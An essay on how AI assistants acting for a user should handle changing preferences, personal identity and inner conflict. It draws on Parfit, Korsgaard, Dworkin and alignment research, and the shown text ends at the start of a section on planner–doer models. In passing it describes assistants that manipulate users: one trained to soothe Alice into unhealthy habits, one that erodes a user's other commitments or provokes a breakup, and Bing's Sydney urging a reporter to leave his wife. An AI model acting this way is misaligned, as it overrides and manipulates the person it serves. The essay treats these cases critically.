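# Personal identity, autonomy and changing preferences in AI assistants that act for a user

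## Why an assistant that acts for someone needs a view of that person

An AI assistant that acts for a user plans and takes actions in her name, such as booking, buying, writing and turning things down. People change while such a system works for them. They give up a diet, lose interest in a career, or ask on Friday for what they swore off on Monday. An assistant that acts for them over months therefore needs some rule for whose wishes to carry out. Philosophers have long debated questions that bear on such a rule in their work on personal identity, autonomy and preference change. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, have studied the same problems mathematically.

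### Assistants, tools and advisers

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines these systems as artificial agents with a natural-language interface whose function is to "plan and execute sequences of actions on behalf of a user", in one or more domains and in line with the user's expectations. The last condition is difficult to apply because a user's expectations change, and the definition does not specify whether the assistant should follow those the user holds now or those held at some other time.

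A tool works only while someone operates it. A woman who types a restaurant's name into a delivery app has already decided what she wants, and the app does not have to assess whether she should want it. An adviser, such as a nutrition chatbot, can remind her that she meant to eat better, but it only produces words, and she still places any order herself. An assistant either places the order for her or does not. One product can play all three roles within an hour.

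By late 2026 several companies offered assistants that act without waiting for a new request. OpenAI announced its dots on 29 September 2026 as "always-on agents", and its *Introducing dots* includes the heading "Dots are an extension of you". OpenAI claims in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* that dots can schedule meetings and make travel arrangements. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give a dot goals and define what it may do alone, partly through settings called Custom Rules.

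An OpenAI dot has tighter limits when nobody has assigned it a task, according to OpenAI help pages quoted in Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. Between conversations, it may read the sources its user has connected and save private notes. Its research tools cannot directly message other people, change content through plug-ins or control a browser, and no Custom Rule lifts those restrictions. On an assigned task, it can run its own browser and cloud computer, and it can repeat a job on a schedule, such as checking the calendar every morning.

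Assistants usually ask the user before spending money. Purchases through ChatGPT Wallet need the user's approval and a biometric check, according to Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose*, though a dot can also make approved purchases with payment details that a shop's website already holds. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Muse as pursuing ongoing goals through connected apps and asking before it sends a message or buys something. But users can also give permission in advance. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, ChatGPT may pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking if the user has authorised this, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French press report on the version of 29 October 2026.

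An approval step protects the user from a surprise purchase, but it doesn't help the assistant decide what to propose or what to do with an instruction she gave in March. For those decisions, the assistant relies on the picture of her it has stored. A dot already works from such a picture, but Search Engine Journal found that, as of 30 September 2026, users could not view or edit its individual memories. Disconnecting an app stopped new access but left the old notes in place. Only a full reset cleared them, and it also deleted the user's conversations and scheduled tasks.

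### Alice's two requests

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) opens with the example of a woman called Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that request and help her order fast food. Both requests are clear and come from her, but the assistant can't carry out both.

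Carroll and colleagues set Alice's original preference against the autonomy of "current Alice". That contrast runs together three questions that can come apart.

Alice gave the assistant a standing instruction, which is a request meant to govern its later actions until she changes or withdraws it. The assistant's client could be the Alice who gave that instruction, the Alice who is hungry now, or one person whose whole life the assistant should serve.

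Her autonomy, meaning her standing to run her own life, seems to favour the present request, but the earlier instruction was also a decision about her own life. Someone who can never bind herself has lost a power that most adults sometimes use.

Someone can be certain that Alice is the same person throughout and still not know whether her resolution or her appetite should decide what she eats for lunch. They can also think the resolution is wiser but believe she is entitled to the burger.

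Now suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's later satisfaction. During training, the assistant learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than continually encouraging good habits, so it ignores her first request and supports the unhealthy routine. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but her earlier self might have found the outcome horrifying and called it manipulation. The company could cause this just by picking a training target, without anyone there adopting a theory of Alice. Carroll and colleagues go on to build a formal model of preferences that change under an assistant's influence.

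### Preferences, values and selves

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and an assistant can learn about it in several ways. Alice's stated preference is the one she reports, such as not wanting to eat fast food. Her revealed preference is the one her choices show, and if she has bought fries on nine of the last ten Fridays, it conflicts with her stated preference. An inferred preference is the assistant's estimate from other evidence, such as her calendar or messages, and she may never have said or done anything that confirms it.

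Those three terms sort preferences by the evidence for them. Two more terms describe the role a want plays in a person's life. A value is a lasting view of what matters, which a person uses to judge both her options and her own preferences. Alice may value both her health and her spontaneity, and either can make her regret a choice. A second-order desire is a desire about which of her desires should move her to act. Alice wants the burger but also wants not to act on that desire. Her instruction to refuse later requests is hard to understand without such a desire, because she gives it expecting the craving and asking for help to resist it. The two sets overlap, since Alice can state a second-order desire and an assistant can infer a value.

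Philosophers also distinguish numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing, from similarity. Two cups from one factory may look exactly alike, but they are still two cups. On the ordinary view, Alice at 25 and Alice at 60 are numerically one human being, even if the older Alice's tastes and opinions are closer to her neighbour's than to the younger Alice's. Most philosophers think that numerical identity, unlike similarity, does not come in degrees. Phrases such as "earlier self" and "present self" are shorthand for the same human being at different times. They leave open how much the differences between those times should matter to anyone acting for that person.

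### Obeying the last request

An assistant that does whatever the user said last still takes a position on identity, autonomy and preferences, though a designer might choose this rule because it looks neutral. When Alice asks for fast food, the assistant orders it. The rule treats the client as Alice at the moment she speaks and gives no weight to her earlier self. It treats autonomy as the power to decide now, without the power to bind one's later choices. It also ranks stated preferences above revealed and inferred ones, and a stated craving above the second-order desire against it.

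Even so, the rule has much in its favor, because it is easy to predict and an assistant that follows it never overrules its user's current request. But no assistant that follows it can provide the service Alice asked for, since her instruction to refuse later requests would lapse as soon as she made one. Wu and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a work trip clashes with a parent–teacher meeting that the user promised weeks ago to attend. An assistant that looked only at the latest message would clear the calendar for the trip. Wu and colleagues would have the assistant look for a later departure, and bring the conflict back to the user if neither obligation can move.

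The rule also fails when an assistant acts unprompted. Suppose Alice orders fast food on Tuesday and says nothing more about it. On Friday, the assistant plans her lunches for the coming week. Tuesday's order may have been an exception to her instruction or may have ended it, and the assistant would plan different lunches in each case. Knowing that the order was the last thing she said doesn't settle which it was, so the assistant needs a view of how the order affected her instruction.

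Refusing every time is no more neutral, because it holds Alice to what she wanted on the day she set up the assistant, which is a case of lock-in. Asking her every time leaves the decision to Alice as she is when she answers.

### Lang's argument against neutrality

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, gives a general argument that designers cannot stay neutral here. He discusses the personalised AI adviser, which helps a person live better by her own standards, and contrasts it with a generic adviser that has a built-in creed, such as Calvinism or utilitarianism. A personalised adviser can be neutral on many questions. For example, it needs no position on whether utilitarianism is true, because it takes its moral starting points from the user.

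Lang argues that the adviser "cannot afford to be theory-neutral" about what values are, how they change, and what it is for a person to fail by her own standards, because it has to deal with changes in the user herself. The adviser works from a model of who she is and who she hopes to become. Sooner or later she will reject something in that model, and the adviser will have to keep it or revise it. If it always revises, it risks indulging caprice and lapses of will, but if it never does, it holds her to values she may have outgrown. Any policy between those extremes rests on some account of values and how they change, and of what counts as a lapse. Lang also proposes a way to tell a real change from a lapse through dialogue between adviser and user, but the argument that designers need some account does not depend on this proposal.

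In a footnote, Lang considers letting each user pick the theory of value change that her adviser applies, so that Alice might choose one at set-up and her neighbour another. His practical worry is that most users will never have considered a view that departs from everyday psychology. The deeper problem is that a user can also revise whatever she can personalise. Suppose Alice picked theory T, which determines when the adviser accepts a change in her outlook, and she now wants theory U. The adviser must vet that revision like any other, and T is its only test. If the switch passes that test, the adviser has relied on T's authority to replace T. Lang finds this paradoxical and self-defeating, and he thinks the problem extends to any personalisation of the method by which an adviser accepts or challenges revisions.

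"Paradoxical" is probably too strong. A club that needs a two-thirds vote to change its rules can use such a vote to switch to a simple majority. That vote remains valid under the new rule because the old rule was in force when the club voted. An orderly handover from T to U looks possible in the same way.

If Alice picked a strict theory, under which the assistant distrusts sudden changes, it may reject her request to drop the theory and leave her stuck with a choice she made freely at set-up. If she picked a lax theory, under which it accepts whatever she says, she could replace the theory on one bad evening. Alice could also choose how hard the theory is to change, but the same question then arises about that choice, and at some point the answer is a default that the developer wrote. So a weaker version of Lang's conclusion still holds, because a designer can leave most of the decision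 to the user but not all of it.

Lang writes about advice but thinks his argument covers any decision support meant to fit a user's values. The argument seems to me even stronger for an assistant.

An adviser that is unsure whether Alice has changed her mind can describe both possibilities and stop there. An assistant that is ordering her lunch can't avoid deciding, because leaving the order open past lunchtime is also a decision.

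### The objection from human assistants

Secretaries and carers help people without a theory of personal identity, so it is fair to ask why software should need one. Carroll and colleagues note that people generally help one another acceptably "even without a unifying theory of assistance under changing selves". This gives them cautious optimism that AI assistants that strike similarly acceptable trade-offs may be possible too.

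The objection is right that an assistant can act for someone without a philosophical theory. If an employer who once told his secretary never to book him on a flight before eight now asks for the 6.40, she will probably mention the old instruction, hear that he means it, and book the seat. But she is following a rule, even if she has never put it into words. When a request conflicts with an old instruction, she asks about it, and she acts on a clear answer.

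Unlike the software, she works for only a few people, sees their faces, and hears about it when she gets something wrong. Tom's Guide expects the extension of dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers to give millions more people a proactive assistant, and a badly chosen default would reach many of them at once.

A defender of the objection could argue that a model trained on enough human conduct might learn the secretary's tact without anyone writing it down. But the assistant in the second half of Alice's story also learned from training how to treat her, and it learned to soothe her. To find out which of the two skills a model has learned, a developer needs test cases with right answers, and writing down the right answer for Alice requires taking a position on her.

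Lang asks for little more than the secretary has. He wants "workable accounts" of value and how it changes, and he allows that an adviser's judgments about apparent changes can be imperfect so long as they are reliable. So an assistant needs a working rule in advance, even if the metaphysics of persons is unfinished. The rule must determine what the assistant does when Alice's requests conflict, and Alice must be able to learn about the rule before she relies on it.

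In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec, reported by Clubic, a user has asked ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask him one question and place the order if he confirms the exception. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it should not ask anything. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI also instructs the model in this document to check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

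Following this rule doesn't require a theory of personal identity, but the rule still favors the present self over the earlier one. The earlier request only prompts the assistant to ask a question, and the present self then decides. That suits a man who wanted help checking his impulses. Alice asked the assistant to refuse any future request, but under this rule she would get a reminder and then her burger. thezvi complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and teach little about difficult cases. The sweets example is easy in that sense, and it doesn't settle whether an assistant owes Alice the refusal she asked for.

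## Deciding how far earlier and later selves are one person

Carroll and colleagues write of an "initial Alice" and a "final Alice", as though two people had claims on the assistant. If they are two people, the initial Alice was trying to control someone else's life when she told the assistant to refuse fast food. If they are the same person, she made a decision about herself and may now want to reverse it. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and four of their accounts lead to different rules for how an assistant should treat an old instruction.

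### The human animal

On the biological view, each of us is a human animal and lasts exactly as long as that animal does. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Olson (2003) defends this view by pointing out that a human animal is sitting in your chair and, since it has a working human brain, it presumably thinks. You are also the thing thinking in that chair, so unless there are two thinkers there, you are the animal. Olson holds that anyone who rejects this faces an awkward choice between denying that human animals exist, denying that they can think, and denying that we are the thinking things located where we are.

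*The Human Animal* (1997) argues that psychological continuity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a human animal to go on existing. On this view, Alice could lose all her memories and still be the same individual.

An assistant built on this view would treat a client's instruction as her own for as long as she lived, even after religious conversion, amnesia or forty years of ordinary change. It would also treat her latest request as her own, so the view doesn't determine which to carry out when the two conflict.

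The rule goes wrong in a case that Olson discusses in his *Précis of The Human Animal*. Surgeons put your cerebrum into another head, and the person who wakes up has your memories and plans. For Olson, the surgeons have only moved an organ from one animal to another, as they might move a kidney. An assistant following the rule would therefore keep serving the body left behind, which has no plans, and turn away the person who remembers setting it up. A defender can reply that identity stays with the animal while our practical concerns follow the psychology. That may be right, but then identity no longer determines whom the assistant should serve.

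### Memory, character and the one-half threshold

John Locke tied identity to memory. On his view, Alice is the person who gave the instruction if she can remember giving it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this clearly false as an account of a person's continued existence. It would mean that nobody could forget anything they had done, yet he could not remember putting on his shirt that morning. He instead uses overlapping chains of memory, in which you remember some of yesterday today, yesterday you remembered some of the day before, and so on. He also counts other direct links, such as the link between an intention and the act that carries it out, or the persistence of a belief, a desire or a trait.

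Parfit then defines two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of particular direct links, and it comes in degrees. It is strong when at least half as many links hold over a day as hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Only continuity can be a criterion of identity, because identity is transitive: if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Strong connectedness is not transitive, since Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before, and the same was true on each earlier day, but he was not strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier. His psychological criterion therefore requires continuity. It also requires that the continuity have the right kind of cause and that no one else be continuous with the earlier person.

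Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 direct links join an adult to herself the day before, so that Parfit's threshold is 500, and that 80% of links survive each five years. Of the 1,000 links to a given day, 800 remain after five years, 640 after ten, 512 after fifteen and 410 after twenty. The count falls below the threshold after roughly fifteen and a half years, so a woman of 45 is no longer strongly connected to herself at 25. But she loses only about one of those links every eight days at first, and the chain never breaks because nearly 1,000 links join each day to the next. She is therefore the same person as the 25-year-old by Parfit's criterion, although fewer than half of the direct links are left.

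Nobody has counts of the psychological links between earlier and later selves, and Parfit says that no precise definition of "enough" links would be plausible. A simple count would also give a liking for olives the same weight as a religious faith.

Parfit thinks that these psychological relations, not identity itself, are what fundamentally matter. He finds it plausible that a commitment weakens as connectedness decreases, a claim he had already defended in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). He argues similarly about punishment, using the example of a ninety-year-old man who deserved his Nobel Peace Prize and who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve punishment. He compares such a later self to a sane accomplice, whose guilt depends on how far he was involved.

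An assistant could apply the same idea by giving an instruction less weight as fewer links remain between the user and the earlier self who gave it. That rule fails for instructions that are meant to last. Suppose a user at 30 tells her assistant to pay a tenth of her salary into a pension and refuse early withdrawals, because she worries that she will want the money at 50. By the invented figures, only 41% of the links remain at that age, so the assistant would become more willing to allow withdrawals at about the time she most wanted it to refuse them, and she would have a smaller pension at 70.

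### The story of a life

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), Schechtman distinguishes two meanings of the question "Who am I?" An amnesiac who asks it wants to know which person in the past she was, which Schechtman calls the reidentification question. A confused adolescent wants to know what sort of person she is and which beliefs and values are truly her own. Schechtman calls this the characterization question, and she thinks analytic philosophers have neglected it in favour of the first. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, she holds that responsibility and compensation depend on the characterization question. Her answer to it is that a person constitutes herself by organising her experience "according to an implicit narrative".

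An assistant could then ask whether an old instruction still fits how its user makes sense of her life. Alice's instruction may belong to a story about getting over an illness. Eating one burger doesn't change that story, but a full recovery might end the part that the instruction belongs to. This test handles the olives and the faith better than counting does, because a faith usually shapes much more of a life than a taste for olives.

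The narrative account is less useful for a user who does not experience her life as a story. The philosopher Galen Strawson calls such people "Episodic", and an assistant would have to make up a story for them from their calendars and inboxes. Mackenzie (2010) uses Elyn Saks's memoir of schizophrenia to question whether Strawson's idea of an Episodic self is coherent. But she argues that Schechtman's account obscures the difference between constituting oneself through narrative and being autonomous. For example, a man might tell a coherent story of duty to a domineering father, and give his assistant instructions that fit it, without being autonomous.

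Schechtman later loosened the requirement. In *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview with her in the Finnish journal niin & näin, the interviewer says that her 2014 book *Staying Alive* compares identity to a piece of music that unfolds over time, and that the book does not require people to have narrative skill. Episodic people meet this looser requirement more easily. But it helps an assistant less, because one unified life can contain both an instruction and its reversal.

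### One agent with one life to lead

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard supposes Parfit has shown that no deep fact makes you the same subject of experiences as the one who will occupy your body later. She argues that you still have practical reasons to regard yourself as the same agent.

Korsgaard first argues that you are one agent at any given moment because you have to act and have only one body to act with. If the two halves of your brain disagreed and each sent its own orders to your limbs, you couldn't get anything done until they agreed. You also deliberate as if you were something over and above your desires that chooses among them. She then extends the argument over time. Careers, friendships and even habits of health take years, so a succession of agents in one body would need each other's cooperation to have any kind of life. She concludes that "You are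 one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the common view that we lead one life because we are one person.

Parfit compares a person to a nation, which is nothing more than its citizens living together on a territory. Korsgaard instead compares a person to a state, which exists once its citizens have adopted a way of making decisions together. If a user's instruction to an assistant is like a law, it binds until she repeals it by making the decision in a way she regards as her own.

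For Korsgaard, some psychological links also matter more than others. A belief you have examined and endorsed is more truly yours than one you picked up in childhood and never questioned. You can change drastically and remain the same person if you brought the change about, and she would allow a coward to cure himself with medication as long as he chose to take it for good reasons. Change that comes wholly from outside does not preserve the continuity she cares about. On this account, the assistant should keep an instruction that serves a plan the user is still carrying out. If the user repeals the instruction, the assistant should accept the repeal, but look into it when something other than the user seems to have caused it.

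Grief is a hard case for this rule. Suppose a man has told his assistant to book a sailing trip every June, and then his brother drowns. He did not choose his horror of boats, but it would be grotesque for the assistant to book the trip for that reason. In her last note, Korsgaard raises the question of change after tragedy or trauma and leaves it open. Another of her notes suggests a partial answer, because a desire that merely arose in someone becomes more his own when he endorses it on reflection. The man could endorse his new aversion, but he might not do so by June, and the assistant would still have to decide whether to book the trip.

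### The nobleman's wife

In Parfit's best-known case about commitment, a wife is in almost exactly the assistant's position. Her husband, a young nineteenth-century Russian, will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and tells her that if he loses them she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age, he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

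Parfit rejects two simpler reasons for her to refuse. The first is that the nobleman's judgement is clouded. You can ignore a friend who begs for cigarettes after asking you never to give him any, because addiction clouds his judgement, but nothing clouds the nobleman's. The second is that he told her to disregard any later request. But most of us think that a person of sound mind can always release someone from a promise made to him. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any contrary order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

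If the biological view is right, the same man made the request and is now withdrawing it, so by the rule about release his wife is free to consent. Psychological continuity gives the same result, since an unbroken chain of psychological connections joins the middle-aged landowner to the young socialist. On connectedness, however, Parfit thinks she might plausibly regard the man she promised as gone, and the husband who now asks as having no power to release her. She would see her promise as she would see one made to a friend, now dead, to help his children.

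On the narrative account, it matters how her husband came to change. If he can explain how years of running an estate taught him that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders, the change is part of his story and she can accept his explanation. But as a young man he told a different story, in which losing his ideals would be the end of him. Schechtman's theory gives the wife no obvious reason to prefer that story to the one he tells now.

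On Korsgaard's account, she should ask whether he changed his mind or merely lost his convictions. If he reconsidered socialism and rejected it, the change is his own and his release counts. If comfort wore his ideals away while he was not paying attention, the considered pledge he made as a young man is more his own than his present wish, and she has some reason to refuse.

Parfit limits his claim about the wife's refusal, saying it is "in part a truth about this woman's beliefs and emotions", because she loves the young man she married and not the cynic he became. A developer cannot use that reason to justify an assistant's loyalty to a user's earlier self. That loyalty would come from a setting that someone chose, and it would need its own justification.

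The young man's position is also odd, because he asks his wife to treat the later landowner as a different person, yet the land he is giving away will belong to that person. The more seriously she takes the idea that they are two selves, the less clear it is that the younger one had any right to give away the older one's property.

### Advance directives in dementia

Doctors and families face this conflict when someone with dementia asks for treatment that she earlier refused in writing. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that respecting her autonomy means following the earlier decision. He points out that we let people act against what they themselves take to be their interests, as smokers do who would prefer not to smoke. We therefore can't be respecting people's choices only because they usually know their own interests best. Dworkin concludes that autonomy protects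 a person's ability to shape a whole life by her own values. He argues that someone with serious dementia has lost that ability, so autonomy no longer gives others a reason to follow her present choices. It still gives them a reason to follow the choices she made before losing it, which Dworkin calls precedent autonomy.

Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later begs for one. In one version, he is competent when the moment comes, finds that he wants to live, and pleads for blood. Dworkin would give it to him, even if everyone is confident that he will be appalled tomorrow. In the other version, he also pleads for blood, but an accident has temporarily deranged him, and Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy. The man will regret the transfusion in both versions, but only when he is competent can his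 change of mind override the document.

Dworkin accepts that this has "austere consequences". If a patient with dementia pleads for treatment that she once refused in a valid document, respecting her autonomy means saying no, though he allows that humanity may be a reason to treat her anyway. He also holds that precedent autonomy requires an actual decision made with these circumstances in mind. A relative's inference from the patient's habits is not enough, however well it fits the rest of her life. This limit bears on assistants with large memories.

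In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in having enjoyable experiences, from critical interests, which are interests in one's life going well by one's own standards. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts Dworkin's discussion of Margo, a woman with advanced dementia whom a medical student described as "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin imagines that she had earlier signed a directive refusing everything but palliative care if she developed dementia. Treating her would serve her experiential interests, but on his view it would damage her critical interest in the life she had meant to lead.

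Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that society has moral and legal duties to protect people with disabilities, and that advance decision-making has shortcomings. Her objection applies even if Margo is the same person who signed the directive, because someone must still decide whether the days she now enjoys matter less than her earlier plan.

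Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), takes a position between them. She agrees with Dworkin that autonomy and critical interests matter, but denies that every patient with dementia has lost the capacity for them. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Time, and Dementia*, describes a patient of this kind, who no longer has any sense of her life as a whole but still cares deeply about certain things, and not only for the experiences they give her. Jaworska holds that such a patient can still value things, which gives her present wishes a standing that a passing urge would lack. *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* goes further and argues that preference changes resulting from dementia are legitimate and deserve weight. The paper also reports that clinical practice already favours the patient's present preferences, contrary to the received view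 among philosophers.

Jaworska's position is the most convincing for patients who still value things, because Dworkin's own reason for respecting choices applies to them at least in part. It offers less guidance about patients who can feel only comfort and discomfort, and Dworkin and Dresser still disagree about them.

Dworkin's argument depends more on personal identity than Dresser's does. He assumes that one person lives through both the competent and the demented stages, and he admits that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if this were false. If the person with dementia were somebody else, the competent person's control over those later years would be paternalism rather than autonomy.

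Dworkin's argument also supports following an old instruction less than the argument's reputation suggests. Alice is competent when she asks for fast food, like the Witness who pleads with a clear head. Dworkin says in a note that people who abandon their settled convictions under great temptation are, at least sometimes, still exercising autonomy. Precedent autonomy would apply to an assistant's decision only if its user had lost the general capacity to direct her life, and the law on advance decisions would then have its own conditions.

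### When only tastes change

Someone could object that theories of personal identity are out of proportion to what assistants do. For example, a man who once asked for aisle seats may now like to look out of the window. An assistant doesn't need such a theory to book him a window seat, and all four accounts agree that he is the same person. His old instruction lapses because it served a taste he no longer has.

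The objection is sound for most of an assistant's work, and it also applies to changes larger than a new seat preference. Korsgaard writes, "You are not a different person just because you are very different." A user who leaves the law to train as a nurse is still the same person, though her assistant should stop sending her job advertisements from law firms.

A follower of Parfit can reply that what matters is connectedness rather than identity. Connectedness comes in degrees, so an earlier self could gradually lose authority without anyone ceasing to exist. But this loss would probably be small over the periods for which most instructions run. If 80% of links survive five years, as in the made-up figures, about 96% survive one year. Alice's two requests might be months apart, and discounting the earlier one by a few per cent could not settle which to follow.

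The reply is stronger when decades separate the earlier and later selves, but it supports two opposite conclusions. The nobleman's loss of his ideals might weaken the young man's claim to govern a life that is no longer much like his, but it might equally weaken the older man's power to release his wife from her promise. Parfit's remarks support both conclusions. He thinks weaker connectedness can reduce the obligation of the person who made a promise, and that a great change in the person who received it can leave nobody able to waive it. An assistant is like the person who made the promise, and its user is like the person who received it and then changed. So even a designer who measured connectedness perfectly would need a separate argument about whether a low score favours the old instruction or the new request.

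*How should we treat our future selves?* makes one such argument. It defends a future self's "right to an open present", meaning her claim to pursue her own principles of action. On that view, an earlier self should not close off her later choices, however closely connected the two are. Another reason to distrust old instructions has nothing to do with selves. The woman who set up her pension at 30 could not have known about her later illness or divorce, so her assistant should ask her about the pension again at 50, even if all 1,000 of her links had survived.

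## Deciding which of a person's conflicting wants to act on

Even an assistant that knows which self it works for may not know what to do, because a person can want incompatible things at the same time. At noon on Friday, Alice wants a burger and also wants not to give in to that desire. Both wants belong to the present Alice, so the assistant can't rank them by deciding how long an old instruction lasts.

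### One person with several goals

AI researchers usually describe an AI system as aligned with a person when it does what the person wants. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) argue in *The self-unalignment problem* that people are not aligned with themselves. They claim that, under most of the definitions researchers use, either a person is clearly not aligned with herself or it is unclear whether she is.

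Their toy model of a person has a set of parts with different goals, a shared picture of the world, and a procedure that turns those goals into action. The parts don't have to be agents themselves. For example, Ruth, an accountant, is deciding at six o'clock whether to stay at the office. Part of her wants a promotion, part of her wants to eat with her children, and part of her wants an early night. All three parts share the same picture of the world, in which the audit is due on Thursday and the last fast train leaves at 6.20. The procedure is whatever happens in Ruth when she decides.

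An assistant that does "what Ruth wants" could carry out whatever she decides or asks for. But decisions reflect a person's wants imperfectly, much as elections do for voters. A capable system may also learn how her competing wants produce her decisions, and then change those wants to get more approval. In Kulveit and Hadshar's example, a user asks for help with being more productive at work. Her friends, family, sport and art all compete with work for her attention, so the assistant could raise her productivity by making her care less about them. It might even understand that she doesn't really want this, and do it anyway because it fits what she asked for.

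The assistant could instead learn what each part of the user wants and find a better compromise between them than she reaches by herself. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks for a nice holiday destination for herself and her partner. The assistant simulates years of her inner debates and concludes that she stays with him only because she fears living alone, and that with enough reflection she would leave, so it books somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel. Even if the assistant is right about her fears, she has not decided to leave, and it has replaced her way of making decisions with its own.

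A developer who trains a model to represent the whole system, including the parts, the picture of the world and the procedure, still has to decide what the model should do with that representation. Kulveit and Hadshar think that something similar to this training happens in large language models, and that it is more or less the default when developers ignore the problem. The developer would probably then give every component more computing power, and the components might grow unevenly. It is fairly easy to calculate how Ruth could earn more and much harder to calculate how she could be a good mother, so the system might end up with a detailed plan for her ambition and a vague one for her love for her children. The result would then depend more on how the system scaled than on what Ruth originally wanted.

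Kulveit and Hadshar also discuss a real conversation from early 2023, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, declared its love for a *New York Times* reporter and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a shocking story that his colleagues would remember, and the chatbot gave him one. They use the case to show that if a developer has no explicit view about inner conflict, almost any behaviour will count as aligned with something the user wanted. They don't claim that Sydney was well aligned.

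### Scoring Ruth's evening

Suppose the assistant manages Ruth's calendar and can score her options for each of her goals, counting an evening at home as zero.

| | Career | Family | Health | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work late | 10 | −6 | −6 | −2 |
| Go home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Working late scores 10 for Ruth's career and −6 each for her family and her health, while going home scores 0 for all three. If the assistant acts on her strongest want, she works late, because the 10 for her career is the score furthest from zero. If it adds up the scores, she goes home, because working late totals −2 and going home totals 0. A third rule allows only changes that harm no part of her, so it keeps whatever is already on her calendar and leaves the decision to whoever filled it in. This is because switching to working late would lower the scores for her family and health by 6 each, and switching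 to going home would lower the score for her career by 10.

Adding up looks the most reasonable of these rules, but it needs a common unit for ambition, love and sleep. If Ruth's career scored 13 instead of 10, the sum would be 1 and she would stay, and nobody could show her which number is correct. Giving each part one vote would avoid this problem, and she would go home by two votes to one. But a mild liking for early nights would then count as much as a lifelong ambition.

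An assistant can often do more for Ruth by finding a better option than by choosing a better rule. Suppose she could work late tonight and leave at three on Friday to take the children swimming, and that this scores 4 for career, 2 for family and 1 for health, for a total of 7. Compared with going home tonight, this harms no part of her. An assistant that can see her whole calendar may notice such a trade when Ruth, hurrying to catch a train at six o'clock, does not. It won't always find one. And if she is already scheduled to stay tonight, even this trade breaks the rule against harm, because her career score falls from 10 to 4.

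These calculations also assume that Ruth's parts share the same beliefs about the world. Kulveit and Hadshar cite a theorem by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. If the machine's policy can't be improved for one party without being made worse for another, with each party judging by its own beliefs, then over time the machine must favour the party whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. The parties are in effect betting on their forecasts, and the best forecaster wins more influence over the machine. In Ruth's case, if her worries about her health came with bad predictions, such as a heart attack every winter, the machine would gradually give her health less weight. Kulveit and Hadshar find this somewhat cruel, and it does seem wrong that a want should count for less because it comes with poor forecasts.

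Ruth could choose the rule herself, but her choice can depend on the rule she uses to make it. Her view about how to settle her own conflicts is a meta-preference, a preference about her preferences. If she uses the strongest-want rule to decide which rule to keep, she keeps that one, because it means working late and her career has the most at stake. If she uses addition, she keeps addition, because it means going home, which has the higher sum. Both results are fixed points, meaning that her wants and the rule support each other and neither gives her a reason to change the other. Kulveit and Hadshar suspect that people have many fixed points, possibly infinitely many.

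Charlie Steiner, in a comment under Kulveit and Hadshar's post, is happy to accept this. He thinks plenty of the fixed points are good, and that any method claiming to find a single right answer is biased somewhere. Kulveit replied that he worries less about the number of fixed points than about people setting up a process they don't understand and ending up somewhere bad. Both points seem right for an assistant. Ruth could live well under either rule, but she should know which one her assistant is using to manage her calendar.

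### Planners and doers

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) formally models a simpler conflict, between a long-term plan and a present temptation. It treats a person as an organisation with one planner and a series of doers, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in his own period, always prefers to spend more, and doesn't care about later doers. The planner cares about the satisfaction that all the doers get from spending, and total spending cannot exceed lifetime income. Shefrin (2025) describes the version published in 1981 as the first formal economic model to divide a decision-maker into two systems.

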